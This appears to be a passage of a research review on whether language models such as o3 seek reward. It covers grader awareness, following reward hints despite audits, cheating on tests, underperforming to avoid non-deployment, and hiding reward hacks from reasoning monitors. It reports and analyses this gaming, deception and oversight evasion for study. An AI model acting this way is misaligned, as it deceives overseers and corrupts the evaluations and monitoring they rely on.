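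The evidence about growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. I would also put little weight on the paper's striking transcripts, which Højmark and colleagues label as cherry-picked, but the percentages don't depend on them.

The measure's most serious limitation for the study of goals is that it can't distinguish an agent that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Either agent would write comprehensions if it believed the grader rewarded them. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, so their results don't rule out the schemer described earlier, but they aren't evidence of a long-term goal either.

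### Conflicts between instructions and reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler conflict. The task in the prompt is to give one kind of number, odd or even, but a stray line of data suggests that the other kind earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the experimenters wrote the hint in a deliberately unreadable programming language, which it decoded step by step.

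The late checkpoint increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled as something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the hint pointed to. One would expect this from a model that uses the concept of reward, and it would be hard to explain as a habit triggered by the layout of the prompt.

Competing considerations had some influence. The experimenters added increasingly emphatic statements that they didn't want the model to use the hint, and separately varied the share of answers they claimed to audit. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the threat of an audit, but still followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. When the prompt promised that a person would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded this was a bluff.

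*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* therefore provides some evidence of a trade-off, but the trade-off may not be between several standing goals. A model whose only goal was reward would also take audits into account, because an audit could reduce its reward. It could even use a statement of what the developers want to predict what they will grade. To test whether the model has a separate goal of satisfying the user's wishes, experimenters would need to vary those wishes while the model remained confident about its reward.

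### Grader awareness and cheating in production models

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. A model can think about a grader without trying to please it, just as a student may know that her essay will be marked and still write what she thinks.

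This kind of reasoning increased during o3's capabilities training, in tests of ability and in tests of good behaviour. In one test the model came to metagame much more while writing about the same amount, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Successful reward hacks remained very rare over that part of training, so there is no clear sign that the model learned this from successful cheating. Thinking about the grader may have helped it solve ordinary tasks by helping it work out what counted as a correct answer.

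Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only metagaming that was visible in the models' text.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude models were aware of a grader without saying so in their written output. According to Højmark and colleagues' review, a monitor that reads internal activations found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts didn't mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes the changes as mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, and reports no serious increase in bad behaviour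 under suppression. This is consistent with a model that adjusts some of its presentation to suit a grader but has other reasons for most of what it does.

Some released models also cheat. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that test set-up. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

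A model's cheating rate is a poor measure of whether it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without thinking about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker that expects its grader to catch cheating has good reason not to cheat, so a fall in cheating could come from better graders rather than better motives.

### Motives that depend on the setting

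Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and don't claim that o3 sought reward everywhere. They suggest that a model might rely on a feel for what satisfies users when it chats, but reason about graders when it writes code. In their experiments, the grader gap grew clearly on short Python problems and in the promise test, but the evidence was mixed for longer programming exercises and for coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

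The Anthropic model mentioned earlier, which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in 2025, shows such a split because it cheats when coding and behaves well in chat. It looks like strong support for the mixture of motivations in Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model.

However, a single motive could produce the same split. Suppose a model's only goal is reward, and it believes that its code is graded by a test program and its conversations by a reward model that favors polite replies. It would cheat on coding tasks and be polite in conversation because it has different beliefs about the two graders.

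Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They could use documents to convince some copies that the chat grader prefers numbered lists and users prefer paragraphs, convince other copies of the reverse, and do the same for a style of code. A model with one general motive should follow the grader's preference in both settings. If reward-seeking is confined to coding, the two groups of copies should differ greatly in their code and hardly at all in their chat responses. The researchers would also have to confirm that the model recalled the documents equally well in both settings.

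OpenAI found another kind of dependence on context. In one test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to underperform. In a second version, it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the first version. Both versions openly described an evaluation, so the increase can't be a fixed reaction to the mention of one. The increase seems to depend on whether thinking about the evaluation is relevant to what the model should do.

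### Whether later training changes the motive

OpenAI trained o3 further, including for safety, before releasing it. Comparing the released model with the late checkpoint can therefore show what happened to the checkpoint's tendencies. The results of OpenAI's comparison varied by test.

In the test with falsified reports, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. But in a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The later training therefore didn't simply remove one general tendency.

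Even the large improvement has two possible explanations. The model may have become honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell which is correct.

Commenters on the number experiment disagree about the same point. Some think the released o3 follows reward hints less often mostly because training gave it better motives, since OpenAI probably didn't train it on puzzles of this kind. Others reply that the released model is still explicit about suspecting a test when it declines to use the hint, and that it still cheats in ordinary use. They conclude that the old tendency is "definitely not completely undone". That modest claim is well supported, but it leaves open how much of the change was genuine.

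There is good theoretical reason to expect old motives to survive, because later training may not penalize them. The maze agents kept an attraction to red objects when nothing in their later training penalized it. Similarly, a model that seeks approval can earn full reward in safety training by being honest whenever the grader rewards honesty. Training then has nothing to correct, and the model may only learn more about what graders like. It would have to misjudge the grader fairly often before its motive reduced its reward.

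Measuring the grader gap before and after safety training would be a more direct test than counting bad actions. If training had revised the motive, the grader's preferences should affect the released model's behavior much less. If training had only taught the model that graders like honesty, it should behave well at first but go back to breaking promises once it believed that the grader rewarded completion. The 33-point gap in the released version of gpt-oss-120b shows that ordinary developer training doesn't always eliminate the tendency to follow the grader's preferences, at least for trivial matters such as how to build a list.

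Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for working out which pressures make a trait more common during training. For example, a model might mention its grader in 10% of answers early in training and 30% later. The habit might have spread because it earns more reward, or because it tends to accompany something else that does. This matters for revision because, in the second case, penalising the habit would leave its cause in place.

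### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Modern models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer, but it may not show all their motives. In the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least some of those actions, and possibly many, came without explicit reasoning about the grader.

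The meanings of words can also change during training. As o3 trained, terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the story. Researchers noticed this only through extensive manual reading, and a program that searched for "grader" would have missed these terms.

Training can make the problem worse when the reward process has access to the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while vocabulary associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

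Suppose a batch of answers contained 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, a batch of the same size contained 126 at the end. The model would mention about 80 of them, down from 89, and the number left unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would think the model was cheating slightly less.

In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause.

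If answers that mention a shortcut receive less reward than answers that use it without mentioning it, training makes the model less likely to mention it. This happens whether or not the network represents anything like an intention to deceive. Reasoning that looks innocent after such training is therefore very weak evidence of an innocent motive.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families by giving them hints to the answers of questions. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. A model that has to work out what an unfamiliar grader checks will probably leave some trace of this in its text, but a model that has already learned to prefer single quotation marks can use them without writing any reasoning about them.
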